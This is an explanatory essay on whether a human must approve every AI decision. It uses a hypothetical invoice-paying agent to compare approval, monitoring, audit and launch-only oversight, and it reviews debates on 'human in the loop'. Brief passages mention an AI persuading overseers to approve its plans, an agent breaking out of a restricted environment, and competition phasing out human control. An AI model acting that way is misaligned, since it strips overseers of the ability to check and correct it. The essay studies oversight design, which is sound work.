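# Must a human approve every AI decision for an organisation to deploy AI safely?

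## What it means for a human to approve an AI decision

Human approval of an AI decision is a safeguard in which a person reviews what an AI system proposes to do and accepts or rejects it before the system acts. It is usually called "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes it as common advice in fields from healthcare to business software. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) counts more than forty US government policies that call for human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions.

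Some people believe an organisation can use AI safely only if a person approves every decision the system makes. Others find this too obvious to state, and others think it is false. The dispute is hard to follow, and harder to settle, because people mean different things by "approve", "decision" and "safely".

### Where a person can stand

A hypothetical manufacturer receives about 200 supplier invoices a week and sets up an AI agent to handle them. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. This one uses an email inbox, the company's purchasing records, its ledger and its bank's payment system. The agent opens each invoice, finds the matching order, checks that the goods arrived and prepares a payment. It can make much the same mistakes as accounts staff, such as paying a bill twice, misreading a total, or sending money to a criminal who has emailed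 "new bank details" on a supplier's letterhead. The company has a clerk and must decide where in this process to involve her.

- She approves each payment. She sees the supplier, the amount and the account number, and no money moves until she presses a button. This is final approval: a person's yes or no, given before an AI system's decision or action takes effect.
- She approves some payments, perhaps those above €10,000, those to a new supplier, and those to an account number that changed last week. The rest go out without her. This is selective approval, and the company can choose the cases by risk, by how hard the payment would be to reverse, or by how uncertain the match between invoice and order is.
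- She monitors. Payments go out on their own while she watches them on a screen, and she can stop one that looks wrong. Engineers and lawyers often call this having a human "on the loop".
- She audits. At the end of the month she pulls a sample of payments that have already gone out. She can't stop any of them, though she can chase the money and have the agent's rules changed.
- She has no part in it, and the finance director approves only the launch. He tests the agent on last year's invoices, caps what it may pay in a day and signs once. After that nobody looks at individual payments.

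All of these are human oversight in the broad sense, which takes in every way that people direct, check, correct or stop an AI system. Only the first is what the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have in mind when they write about human-in-the-loop control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define it as an arrangement where "every AI decision or action requires review and approval by a human". They call it an extreme form of oversight and insist that it is not another word for oversight. (They also reject it as a general rule, because they expect the human to become a rubber stamp or a cheaper and less safe system to win.)

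Final approval and monitoring differ in what happens when the human does nothing. If the clerk is off sick, no supplier gets paid under final approval, whereas under monitoring every payment goes through, including the fraudulent one. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their whole classification on this difference. When a person must approve, the process can't produce an effective decision without her, but when she only monitors, it runs to its end unless she diverts it. They point out that an older, influential scale of automation puts the two on neighbouring levels, as if one were just slightly more automatic than the other. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it acts unless the human objects within a limited time. The clerk's screen could look almost identical in both designs, with a button beside each payment, but only in the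 second does the payment go through if she doesn't respond.

Auditing differs from monitoring because it happens after the payment has taken effect, regardless of how long the delay is. An auditor can therefore only change how the agent handles later invoices. The finance director sets limits in advance on what the agent may do. Baum and Laux would count this as continuing human control only if he can later review the agent's behaviour and revise the limits. They regard a setting that nobody can revisit as just part of the design.

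A company can combine several kinds of human oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layers of oversight based on the stakes, with a person approving individual decisions only when they exceed a set value or affect vulnerable people. For the invoice agent, the director might set a cap and the clerk might approve large sums, with an audit each month.

Placing the clerk at the right point in the process also doesn't ensure that she reviews decisions properly. She needs the time, the information and the authority to say no, and even with all three she may fail in several recognised ways. Rubber-stamping is approving something without examining it. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

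In Baum and Laux's terms, a person who clicks "approve" on everything without judging it is still a gate, but not an overseer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who review students' conversations with an AI, adopts the same view. Baum and Laux use "oversight" more narrowly than most people do, reserving it for people who stand outside the process and can correct it. But rubber-stamping is also a problem under Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, which requires review as well as approval, because a clerk who clicks without looking approves decisions without reviewing them.

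### Why "human in the loop" means so many things

The "loop" in "human in the loop" was originally a control engineering term. A sensor measures what a machine is doing, a controller compares that with what the machine should be doing, and a correction goes back to the machine, in a repeating cycle. Smith (1967), in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, devoted a volume subtitled *Man in the Loop* to the pilot's place in this cycle. Early aircraft were unstable without a pilot to steady them. Smith modelled the pilot much like any other component, with a reaction delay that was normally between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. He observed that as autopilots took over stabilising the aircraft, the pilot's main role shifted to managing its systems. He also argued that a pilot who may have to take over must follow the loop closely anyway, so the designer may as well give him an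 essential part in it rather than leave him only to watch.

Debates about weapons changed the meaning to authorisation. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted robotic weapons into three kinds. A human-in-the-loop weapon uses force only on a human command, a human-on-the-loop weapon acts under an operator who can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon acts with no human input. The report also applied the label "fully autonomous" to some human-on-the-loop weapons, where the supervision is so limited that it hardly counts. In the United States government's directive, the term "autonomous weapon system" also covers weapons that a human supervises, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) explains.

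In machine learning, the human in the loop is more like a teacher. People label examples, sometimes the ones the system is least certain about, and the labels go back into training. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, accept that this is a real loop but add that nobody designed it for oversight. If a hundred people had labelled old invoices to train the manufacturer's agent, there would have been humans in that loop, but nobody would have reviewed what the agent sent to the bank. Wilson and colleagues also mention the everyday sense of the phrase, in which keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping her informed, usually without expecting her to do anything.

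These senses now coexist in official and commercial language. The European Commission's ethics guidelines of 2019 define human-in-the-loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", according to the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. A capability to intervene is much weaker than a requirement to do so. A clerk who could open any payment but opens none would seem to satisfy the Commission's wording, though she plainly fails Narayanan and Kapoor's. Crootof and colleagues use the phrase for an individual involved in "a single, particular algorithmic decision", without specifying what the involvement consists of. They chose that wording because it reflects how regulators tend to think, though they call it problematic themselves. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of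 Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), trace "in the loop" to engineering, where they say it required a human who could halt the system, a person many writers would call a monitor.

Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* found that technology companies use the phrase in three ways. In one, the human gives a chatbot its instructions. In another, the AI hands over to a person at key moments, as OpenAI's Operator agent did when it needed a user's password or card number. In the third, a person checks the finished work. So when a vendor tells the manufacturer that its invoice agent keeps a human in the loop, the manufacturer has learned very little about what that human does. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the human takes part in training or in the decisions themselves. If the human takes part in the decisions, they suggest asking what effect that person has and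 what evidence there is for it. Where no effect is evident, they suspect "humanwashing", by analogy with the greenwashing of polluting products.

### What counts as one decision

Even if everyone agreed on Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, which covers "every AI decision or action", they would still have to settle what counts as one decision, because an agent's work doesn't come divided into decisions. To pay one invoice, the agent might take ten actions, such as opening the email, looking up the supplier, checking the delivery note and sending the transfer. An agent can ask its user to allow or refuse an action by sending a permission prompt. If the agent sends the clerk a prompt before each action, she answers 2,000 of them a week. If it asks only before each payment, she answers 200. If it collects the week's payments into a single run on Friday, she approves once. A company could adopt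 any of these arrangements and plausibly say that a human approves every decision. The range is wider for bigger tasks, since closing the books for the year might take hundreds of actions and end in one signature.

Baum and Laux argue that whether someone is a gate or a switch depends on how one divides up the process. Their example is a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in. The same driver is a gate for the lane change and a switch for the route. A person can influence the emergency braking only by adjusting the settings beforehand.

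Every choice of unit lets some bad decisions through. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent accepts the criminal's letter as genuine and changes the supplier's account number in the company's records. On Friday the clerk checks the payment against the records and approves it because they match. If she had been prompted for every action, she could have refused the change, but only if she noticed that one prompt among the week's 2,000. A rule about payments also misses some decisions entirely, whatever its unit. If the agent wrongly marks an invoice as a duplicate and files it away, the supplier goes unpaid and there is no payment for anyone to approve.

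It seems sensible to let the agent read whatever it needs and to require human approval only when it changes something, such as a record or a bank balance. This compromise is already selective approval, because someone has decided in advance which actions matter enough to need a human.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who says that a human should approve AI decisions may be making any of these claims:

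1. Approval is helpful. It prevents some harm that would otherwise happen.
2. Approval is sufficient for safety. If a person approves every decision, the deployment is safe, whatever else it lacks.
3. Approval is necessary for safety. Unless a person approves every decision, the deployment is not safe.
4. The law requires approval.

The clerk's decisions show that evidence for one claim may not support another. On Monday she notices that the agent is about to pay a bill twice, and refuses. This supports the first claim but not the third, because an automated action check (software, often itself an AI model, that allows or blocks an agent's action before it runs) might have compared the invoice numbers and blocked the payment without her. On Friday she approves the transfer to the criminal. This counts against the second claim but not the first, since approval can be worth having without stopping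 every harmful action. Its worth depends partly on its catch rate, the share of harmful actions that a check stops.

Few people defend the second claim explicitly, though it can slip in as an assumption. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) describes two jobs for the human, which are to spot and correct misbehaviour and to be accountable for it. The paper also notes the suggestion that putting an expert in this role solves the problem of regulation. The fourth claim is separate, since lawmakers may want a human there for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. Crootof and colleagues list nine kinds of role for the human in the loop, including protecting people's dignity, providing accountability and adding friction. A legal duty to have the clerk approve payments would bind the company even if she never caught a mistake.

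The third claim, that an organisation can use AI safely only if a person approves every decision, is the easiest of the four to refute. Because it covers all deployments, a single deployment that is acceptably safe without a person approving each decision would refute it. Narrower claims could still be true, such as that no agent should send a million euros without a person's approval.

Much then depends on what "acceptably" means. Baum and Laux remark that there is no ground truth for "safe enough", and nobody should expect one for invoices either. But the company can set a standard before it looks at the results, and its own record from the years when people did the work is a reasonable place to start. Suppose its clerks used to send one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account. If the agent, working under its daily cap and monthly audit with no one approving individual payments, does no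 worse over a long enough period, and never loses more at once than the company can bear, the necessity claim is false as a general rule. The period must be long because, at 200 invoices a week, an agent that misdirected payments twice as often as the clerks would still have about a 60% chance of making no such error in a quarter.

A defender of the necessity claim could also reply that the finance director approved the launch, so a human did approve what the agent does. This reply preserves the claim by counting the whole deployment as a single decision. The claim then requires only a signature at the start, which a badly run deployment can have as easily as a good one.

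## The argument for approving every decision, and the objection that it is obvious

One acceptably safe deployment would be enough to refute the necessity claim, but some people believe it, and their reasons are not silly. In a comment on *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter Understanding AI, one reader called it obvious that healthy organisations will always have a human give final approval to "any decision that an AI makes". The reader added that an organisation that doesn't is "asking for trouble".

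The comment stops there, but a defender could spell out the reasoning like this:

1. AI systems make mistakes, and nobody can reliably predict which decisions will be wrong.
2. Some of those mistakes are permanent.
3. A person can recognise some of them in time.
4. Someone has to answer for the result.
5. So a person should have the final say on every decision.

The four premises are all at least partly true. The conclusion claims a good deal more than they support.

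### Unpredictable and permanent mistakes

There is a good case for the first premise. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue that the inner workings of AI systems are inscrutable and that their results are often reasonable but not highly reliable. Jones (2026), in a lecture at Gresham College, adds that people use general-purpose systems such as large language models in such varied ways that there is no single ground truth to test them against. Testing alone therefore can't make them safe, and Jones thinks people have to contain them by filtering their inputs and outputs, monitoring their behaviour and staying involved in decisions.

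Still, an organisation may be able to estimate how many mistakes an AI will make even if it can't predict each one. The manufacturer with the invoice agent can't know which of next week's 200 payments will be wrong, but it can learn roughly how many will be by running the agent on last year's invoices. That estimate depends on the new invoices resembling last year's, and they may not. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that a model's performance can drift over time and that attackers can target it in ways that are hard to detect.

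Unpredictability is also the best reason for wanting approval of every decision and not just some. If nobody can tell where the mistakes will fall, the company may not know which payments to send to the clerk. But people can often predict what a mistake would cost without predicting the mistake. A €40 payment for printer paper can lose the company about €40, however strangely the agent behaves, while a €400,000 payment can lose it far more. Even so, small losses add up, and a harmless-looking step can do damage later, as when the agent accepted a criminal's letter and changed a supplier's account number. The company can add account changes to the clerk's list once it has thought of them, but it will probably overlook some other risky decision.

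The second premise is plainly true. A bank may be unable to get money back from a criminal, and nobody can call back a nuclear missile. Hendrycks and colleagues want humans in the loop on key decisions, partly to double-check the irreversible ones, and they think a human must always make the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But plenty of mistakes are easy to reverse. Version control systems record every change to code, so programmers can quickly restore an earlier version if an agent breaks something. If the invoice agent files a genuine bill as a duplicate, the supplier complains and gets its money a few weeks late. The second premise gives no reason to have a person approve decisions like these.

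### Whether a person can catch the mistake in time

The third premise requires very little, since approval can help even if the person recognises only some mistakes. But she still has to see the mistake, understand it and have time to stop it. LexBlog's *AI Security: A Human in the Loop Is Essential. It's Not Enough* (2026) describes how each of these can fail. Busy people who face frequent outputs start to approve anything that isn't obviously wrong. They may believe they are reviewing a whole decision when they are reading a summary that leaves out the assumptions and intermediate steps. An AI system can also produce work much faster than anyone can evaluate it.

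The Understanding AI essay describes this sort of trouble with Claude Code, an AI programming agent that runs commands on the user's own computer. Claude Code asked for permission before doing anything potentially harmful. The writer, who was testing it, often didn't understand what it wanted to do or why, got annoyed at repeatedly approving commands, and started giving it blanket permission for many common ones. This is one person's experience, but that person knew the risks and was writing about how to supervise agents.

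Speed causes a different problem under final approval than under monitoring. The writers for the Carnegie Council, in their criticism of "human on the loop", warn that decisions may come too fast for a person to intervene appropriately. An agent that needs final approval can't act before the clerk answers, so work queues up instead, and some decisions are too urgent to wait.

Another Understanding AI reader objected that the essay's main example was a company planning a factory, where the speed of decisions hardly matters. The reader suggested thinking about a bodyguard, the police or the military instead. You wouldn't want your bodyguard to slow down to check for mistakes, especially if your enemy had let its own AI attack you without human interference. Where speed is very important, the reader argued, people will end up leaving the AI free to act.

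The author agreed that physical combat is one of the harder cases. They expected militaries to hand some decisions to automated systems, with bad consequences, but thought people would keep the larger and slower decisions. A military might let a drone choose when to fire at its assigned target, while generals decide which kinds of target to attack and how many drones to send. Waymo's driverless cars already make their second-by-second driving decisions alone.

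This division is sensible, and it means that a human no longer approves every decision. A passenger who had to approve each use of the brakes would be in more danger than one who didn't. For actions like that, requiring approval makes the system less safe even if the approver is attentive and competent.

The third premise also depends on the person judging at least some cases better than the AI does. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and a vice-president at Amazon Web Services, told Axios that "not all humans are trustworthy". Gaube and colleagues note that human overseers can introduce inaccuracies and biases of their own. For example, a clerk who stops some fraudulent payments may also stop some legitimate ones.

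However, a person may catch a problem without being cleverer than the AI, because she may have information that the AI lacks. The Understanding AI essay describes an imagined chief executive who looks at an AI's blueprint for a factory and realises that she forgot to mention an important design goal. Other people might object because of private conversations with customers or policymakers. A more intelligent AI would still lack this information if nobody had put it where the AI could find it.

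Several Understanding AI readers weren't reassured. One argued that approval works only if the AI can't persuade people to approve its plans. Another predicted that workers who keep hearing about a "superhuman AI" would defer to it, as people often defer to experts, and mentioned lawyers who had already accepted false output. The author replied that some of those lawyers got into serious trouble and that the profession learned to check before filing. This reply works for mistakes that are discovered in a profession that can punish them, but it doesn't help much with a mistake so persuasive that nobody finds it.

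### Who answers for the result

The fourth premise is about responsibility, and someone could accept it even if the approver never caught an error. Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position* gives an example of a choice that technical skill can't settle. One way to make a system fairer between groups is to make it work worse for the group it serves best, which isn't what most people want. Deciding what is "fair enough" therefore takes values. This is a good reason for people to set the standard a system must meet, but a weaker reason for them to approve every application of that standard.

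People answer all the time for things that they didn't approve. When the manufacturer's clerks paid the invoices by hand, the finance director was responsible for the payments even though he never saw most of them. He can be responsible for the agent's payments in the same way. (Whether a court would agree is a separate question.)

Approval can also put responsibility on the wrong person. Gaube and colleagues worry most that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. A clerk who gets twenty seconds for each payment may take the blame for a fraud she had no real chance of spotting. Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that a company should make a named person responsible and let that person object without penalty, because otherwise no one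 will step in to stop the system.

### From important decisions to all decisions

Even if all four premises are true, they support only the conclusion that a person should check a decision if a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, if she has a fair chance of spotting it, and if waiting for her does less harm than the mistakes she would catch. A defender needs another premise to conclude that a person must approve *every* decision, because the second and third premises are about only *some* mistakes.

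She could add that nobody can tell in advance which decisions matter. This is sometimes true of a new system, but rarely of everything a system does. *Human in the loop in AI risk management*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, discusses a customer service chatbot. Periodic oversight may be enough when the chatbot tells a customer where to find a form, but approving a reimbursement may need a human. An organisation can distinguish these cases without understanding how the chatbot works internally.

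Approving everything might be harmless if checking took no time, but at three minutes each, the clerk needs ten hours a week to approve 200 payments. If the agent sends her a permission prompt before every action, and she takes one minute over each of 2,000 prompts, she needs more than 33 hours. The company would then have automated its invoices but still need someone almost full-time to approve the agent's work. She would also spend as much time on a prompt to open an email as on one to change a supplier's bank details, so the prompts that don't matter would take her attention from the few that do.

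It makes more sense to approve everything for a limited time. A company doesn't yet know how a newly installed agent will behave, and a clerk who reviews its decisions properly can find out how often it goes wrong and on which kinds of invoice. Cognizant, a large IT services company, seems to be doing something like this. Its chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, told TechTarget that people must sign off on the transactions its agents initiate, based on criteria such as legal review, regulations or ethics. The company wants to let the agents decide more on their own as it comes to trust them more. In some cases, one agent reviews another's work and calls in a human for a particular transaction. This is a reasonable way to start, but if the necessity claim were true, Cognizant could never safely move past it.

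### What the defenders of human approval propose

Most serious defenders of human approval don't ask for it on every decision. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI decision-making shouldn't become fully autonomous, and they ask for humans in the loop "on key decisions". Their reasons, that AI systems are inscrutable and not reliable enough, apply to trivial decisions as much as to important ones. Since they don't ask for approval of the trivial ones, they must also be taking the stakes into account.

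They are mainly worried that competition will remove the human even where everyone wants to keep one. In their story, military leaders stress for years that a human must stay in the loop for major decisions. Each side would prefer less automation but doesn't trust its adversaries to hold back, so each gradually phases the human out. Then one side's system detects an attack that isn't happening and retaliates, the other side's systems respond, and the war is over before anyone works out how it began. To prevent this, they want countries and companies to coordinate on keeping humans involved, and they want regulation to hold competitors to a common standard.

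In a short talk called *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested requiring human approval only for consequential actions, but with a much more demanding form of review. AI systems would enforce this "leash" themselves by asking a human before doing something like making a large enough transaction or firing someone. The human would have to understand the reasons for the action and its pros and cons rather than just press "Okay", so the AI might have to teach her the background first and even give her a quiz.

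For the invoice agent, the quiz might ask who told the company about the supplier's new bank details and how anyone confirmed them. A clerk who had to answer that would be much more likely to notice the fraud than one who only compared the payment with the company's records. But she couldn't take 200 quizzes a week, so Schulman's kind of approval is practical only if the agent asks for it rarely.

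Schulman himself calls the idea "deeply flawed". He says it would slow things down, so people would want to get rid of it. He is more worried that once regulators get involved, workers in every occupation would press them to stop AI systems from doing things they ought to be able to do, and the public would lose many of the benefits of AI. He compares this with the New York subway, where he says trains still have conductors because their union lobbied for it.

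His reason for wanting the leash also differs from the argument above. He thinks it could be useful now, for instance by stopping an AI assistant from giving a user's password to a phishing site. But he starts from a future in which people have kept the most powerful AI systems basically doing what they intend. Even then, companies run by AI could operate much faster than companies run by humans, and there would be strong economic pressure to give AI more power over everything, perhaps including armies and governments. Requiring approval would be a way for humans to stay in control. On this view, even an AI with a perfect safety record could be a problem. This is a serious reason to want human approval, but it too applies to important decisions, since humans wouldn't lose control of the future by leaving routine purchases unapproved.

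The Understanding AI essay rejects step-by-step approval but defends human review of high-stakes plans. It responds to a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, who feared that organisations might have to "cut back on expensive human verification of AI decisions" or lose to competitors that did. The essay's author thinks this is a false choice, because an agent can work without interruption in a restricted environment where it can't do much damage, and people can review the finished proposal before anyone carries it out. Companies already handle new products, factories and clinical studies this way.

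The author doesn't expect competition to end this kind of review, because carrying out a plan usually takes much longer than reviewing it. If an AI designs a factory in five minutes and building it takes years, a month of review makes little difference. Banks and hospitals could already work faster with fewer checks, but they keep the checks because a serious mistake would harm them more than the delay does.

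That seems right about factories. It is less convincing for payments, which take seconds to carry out, so the review might be the slowest part of the process. The argument also depends on how capable AI becomes. Readers of Understanding AI objected that a restricted environment works only if the agent can't break out of it. The author, who doesn't really believe in superintelligence, was willing to assume that such methods would hold up.

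### Whether the claim is too obvious to discuss

Someone could also object that there is no need to argue about this, because a human should obviously have the final say. They might mean that a human always decides in the end, that everyone already agrees, or that "keep a human in the loop" is too vague to be worth saying.

Dan Davies comes close to saying that a human always decides anyway. In his newsletter, Back of Mind, he argues that an agent's work has to end at some point and that a human then has to judge whether it succeeded. The human accepts the result or changes something and starts again, and this is the loop. For Davies, the only open questions are where to put the human and how often to call on her. He says mathematical proofs may be an exception because software can check them, though a person might still need to confirm that the AI had proved the theorem she asked about.

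One of his readers gave an example from infrastructure planning. A model scores many possible projects, the reader and a manager discuss the scores and rank the projects, and an executive director decides on the final list. An AI could do the scoring, the ranking or both, and it would make no difference to the director.

But the director decides before anyone builds anything, which Davies's argument doesn't require. Another of his readers pointed out that software developers use "human in the loop" to mean that a person must approve harmful or irreversible actions before the system takes them. If you have an AI write software and put it straight online, you will eventually judge whether it worked, but by then it may have published all your customers' credit card numbers. Likewise, the manufacturer's accountant would find out at the end of the month that the agent had paid a criminal. A human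 would have judged the result, as Davies says, but only after the money was gone. His claim is true of careless deployments as well as careful ones, so you can't use it to tell whether a deployment is safe.

There is plenty of evidence that people already agree on at least the phrase "human in the loop". A journalist reports in Sage Loves Tech that executives regularly tell her "of course, you have to have a human in the loop" and move on without elaborating. *The Myth of Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)* (2025), by the digital agency WeAreBrain, says the agency barely discussed the idea in its earlier book because it "felt self-evident". A 2025 post on Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, argues that EU technology law consistently inserts humans as safeguards and often risks getting only the appearance of oversight.

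But widespread agreement doesn't make a claim true, and people have disputed this one for years. In *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm*, Kak and Green (2021) challenged what they saw as a global convergence on policies that require human oversight. People who use the phrase also don't usually mean that a human should approve everything, and two executives have described what sounds more like selective approval. The chief executive of Docusign told Axios that systems need checkpoints for human judgment, with verification "when appropriate". George Lee of Goldman Sachs said that the bank uses human "checkers", especially for sensitive workflows.

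Some well-informed people reject the stronger claim. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thought it "unlikely to be realistic" to count on a person being involved every time an agent acts, according to a Reuters report on her June 2026 speech, *Agents of change* (Seers, 2026). She was arguing that finance might need new rules for AI agents, so she can hardly have meant that they need no control. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the claim too. All three could be wrong, but a claim that they reject after thinking about it isn't obvious.

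The complaint about vagueness is the most useful of the three. When someone at an industry event repeated that AI needs a human in the loop, Debrah Harding, managing director of the market research body MRS, asked, "Will my mum do?" Research World's *The Problem with "Human in the Loop"* uses the story to argue that the human needs enough expertise to challenge the AI's work. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, thinks the phrase reassures people because it makes them imagine a watchful person who will step in expertly. DPEX Network's *'Human-in-the-Loop' Is Not a Magic Wand* recommends asking how many outputs the person must review, how complex they are and how much time each one needs.

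These details can matter even when everyone agrees that a human makes the final decision. Sage Loves Tech describes a dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for fully autonomous weapons but would allow it for targeting if a human made the final decision. Military experts have warned that this person may spend only seconds on each target the AI recommends.

The rule that a human must approve every decision settles what the reviewer looks at, but not who she is, how long she gets or what happens if she refuses. A usable version for the manufacturer might have an experienced accounts clerk spend three minutes on each payment, with the order and the delivery note in front of her. She would phone the supplier on a number she already has if the bank details have changed, and could hold any payment without getting into trouble. The company can work out what this costs,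 test whether it stops fraudulent payments, and compare it with a version in which the clerk reviews only large payments and changed bank details, with much more time for each.

The reader who called the strong claim obvious thought it was similar to the argument of Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. *AI as Normal Technology* and the essay that prompted the comment both reject the claim. The confusion is understandable, because "a human has the final say" could describe an executive who reviews a plan for a new factory or a clerk who answers 2,000 prompts a week.

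## The view of AI as normal technology, and what earlier automation did with human approval

Narayanan and Kapoor want people to stay in control of AI, but they reject human approval of every decision as a poor way to achieve that. They make this argument in only a few sentences of a long essay, and it relies on the essay's account of how people adopt new technology.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that it will change society over decades, much as other powerful technologies did. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean dull or harmless. They contrast this view with a picture of AI as something like a new species, which might become superintelligent and escape human control.

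### Why AI may spread slowly even if it improves quickly

Narayanan and Kapoor use "invention" for new AI methods, such as large language models, and "innovation" for the products that companies build with them. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, can require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws. Invention can move very fast without speeding up innovation or diffusion. If a much better model came out tomorrow, the manufacturer with the invoice agent would still need a vendor to connect it to the ledger, a finance director to decide what it may pay, and a clerk who knows what it tends to get wrong.

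The main historical example in "AI as Normal Technology" is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed it gained little until they rearranged whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

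Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests. In real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor think failures like this explain why organisations are slow to use complex AI where mistakes are serious, and they expect organisations to remain slow.

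Even if all this is right, it doesn't settle what the manufacturer should do with its clerk. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) says that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so a reader can accept one and doubt the other. Slow diffusion gives organisations time to develop good controls, but they still have to work out which ones to use. Attackers, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in a May 2026 essay, can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Someone forging supplier letters can use the latest model on the day it comes out.

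### The argument against approving every decision

Narayanan and Kapoor describe two opposite extremes in how people talk about controlling AI. At one end is model alignment, which means training a model to behave as people intend and then leaving safety decisions to it while it runs. At the other, a human second-guesses everything it does. They think both have a role, but a very limited one. Their argument against the human-in-the-loop extreme has roughly these steps:

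1. In most situations, having a person approve every decision takes away much of the benefit of automation.
2. An organisation that has lost the benefit will want it back.
3. It can get it back by letting the approver hurry, until she is a rubber stamp.
4. If it insists on careful approval instead, it loses out to a competitor with a cheaper and less safe system.

In 2026, Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92 in fees. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors doubted much of this, because the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines and Google hadn't clearly said whether people had to approve or fix anything during the final run. But they accepted it as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. There would be little point in using agents for such a run if someone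 had to approve every step.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that organisations won't keep up careful approval of every decision. Their argument doesn't show that approval fails to catch mistakes. A clerk who reviews payments properly makes them safer for as long as the company is willing to pay for her time. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers really do start approving decisions without checking them.

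The argument is weak against having a person approve a few large decisions, such as the plan for a factory, where a review adds little to the total time. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept this, since their list of promising controls includes AI systems that learn when to refer a risky or uncertain decision to a person. The list also includes audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access, and automatic stops.

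Narayanan and Kapoor predict that as AI improves, people will spend more of their working time controlling it and specifying what it should do. They compare this to the change in manual work. Most jobs were manual labour before the Industrial Revolution, but factory workers now spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and checking quality. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says a similar shift is already happening in programming. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code and delivering it. AI now does most of the writing, while people still decide what is worth building, verify the result and answer for it, so they approve the finished software without having approved each line.

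The essay also warns that organisations will always be tempted to have AI carry out larger tasks from end to end, which makes its work harder to understand and control. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to laws whose requirements depend only on whether a decision is fully automated. Under such a law, the manufacturer would face the same burdens as a company with no controls, despite its payment cap and monthly audit.

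### Where the two positions agree, and what competition does

Defenders of universal approval and Narayanan and Kapoor want much the same thing, but by different means.

| | Approval of every decision | AI as normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Who should be in control | People | People and organisations |
| Consequential uses | Be cautious, because some mistakes are permanent | Be cautious, test in less critical settings first, and regulate |
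| Which control | A person's yes or no before each action | Several controls, with people involved where they are most useful |
| Who enforces it | The approver, one decision at a time | Mostly the market, with regulation to fill the gaps |
| What competition does | Tempts organisations to drop the approver, so they must resist it | Removes universal approval, but also punishes badly controlled AI |

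*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's view on almost everything about the long run. But the two sides agree about caution. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) expected AI to remain unsuitable until at least 2029 for settings that demand very high reliability, because it would keep making rare but persistent errors. It would therefore be odd to read the normal-technology view as permission to take people out of such settings.

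The main disagreement is over whether competition rewards safety. Narayanan and Kapoor say that "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Their best evidence is from driverless cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry in safety, whereas Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had a lax safety culture and had to sell its driverless unit. They think safety caused much of this difference in success. It probably did, but these are only a few companies in one industry, and a regulator took away Cruise's licence, so the example is at least as good an argument for regulation as for leaving safety to the market.

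They also say both that competition can make a careful company lose to "a less safe solution" and that it punishes badly controlled AI. These claims are in tension, but they can both be true if approving every decision costs more than the extra errors it prevents, while having no controls costs more than it saves. This seems plausible for invoices. When the agent pays a criminal, the manufacturer loses its own money, so it has a good reason to keep some controls but little reason to have the clerk read every €40 bill.

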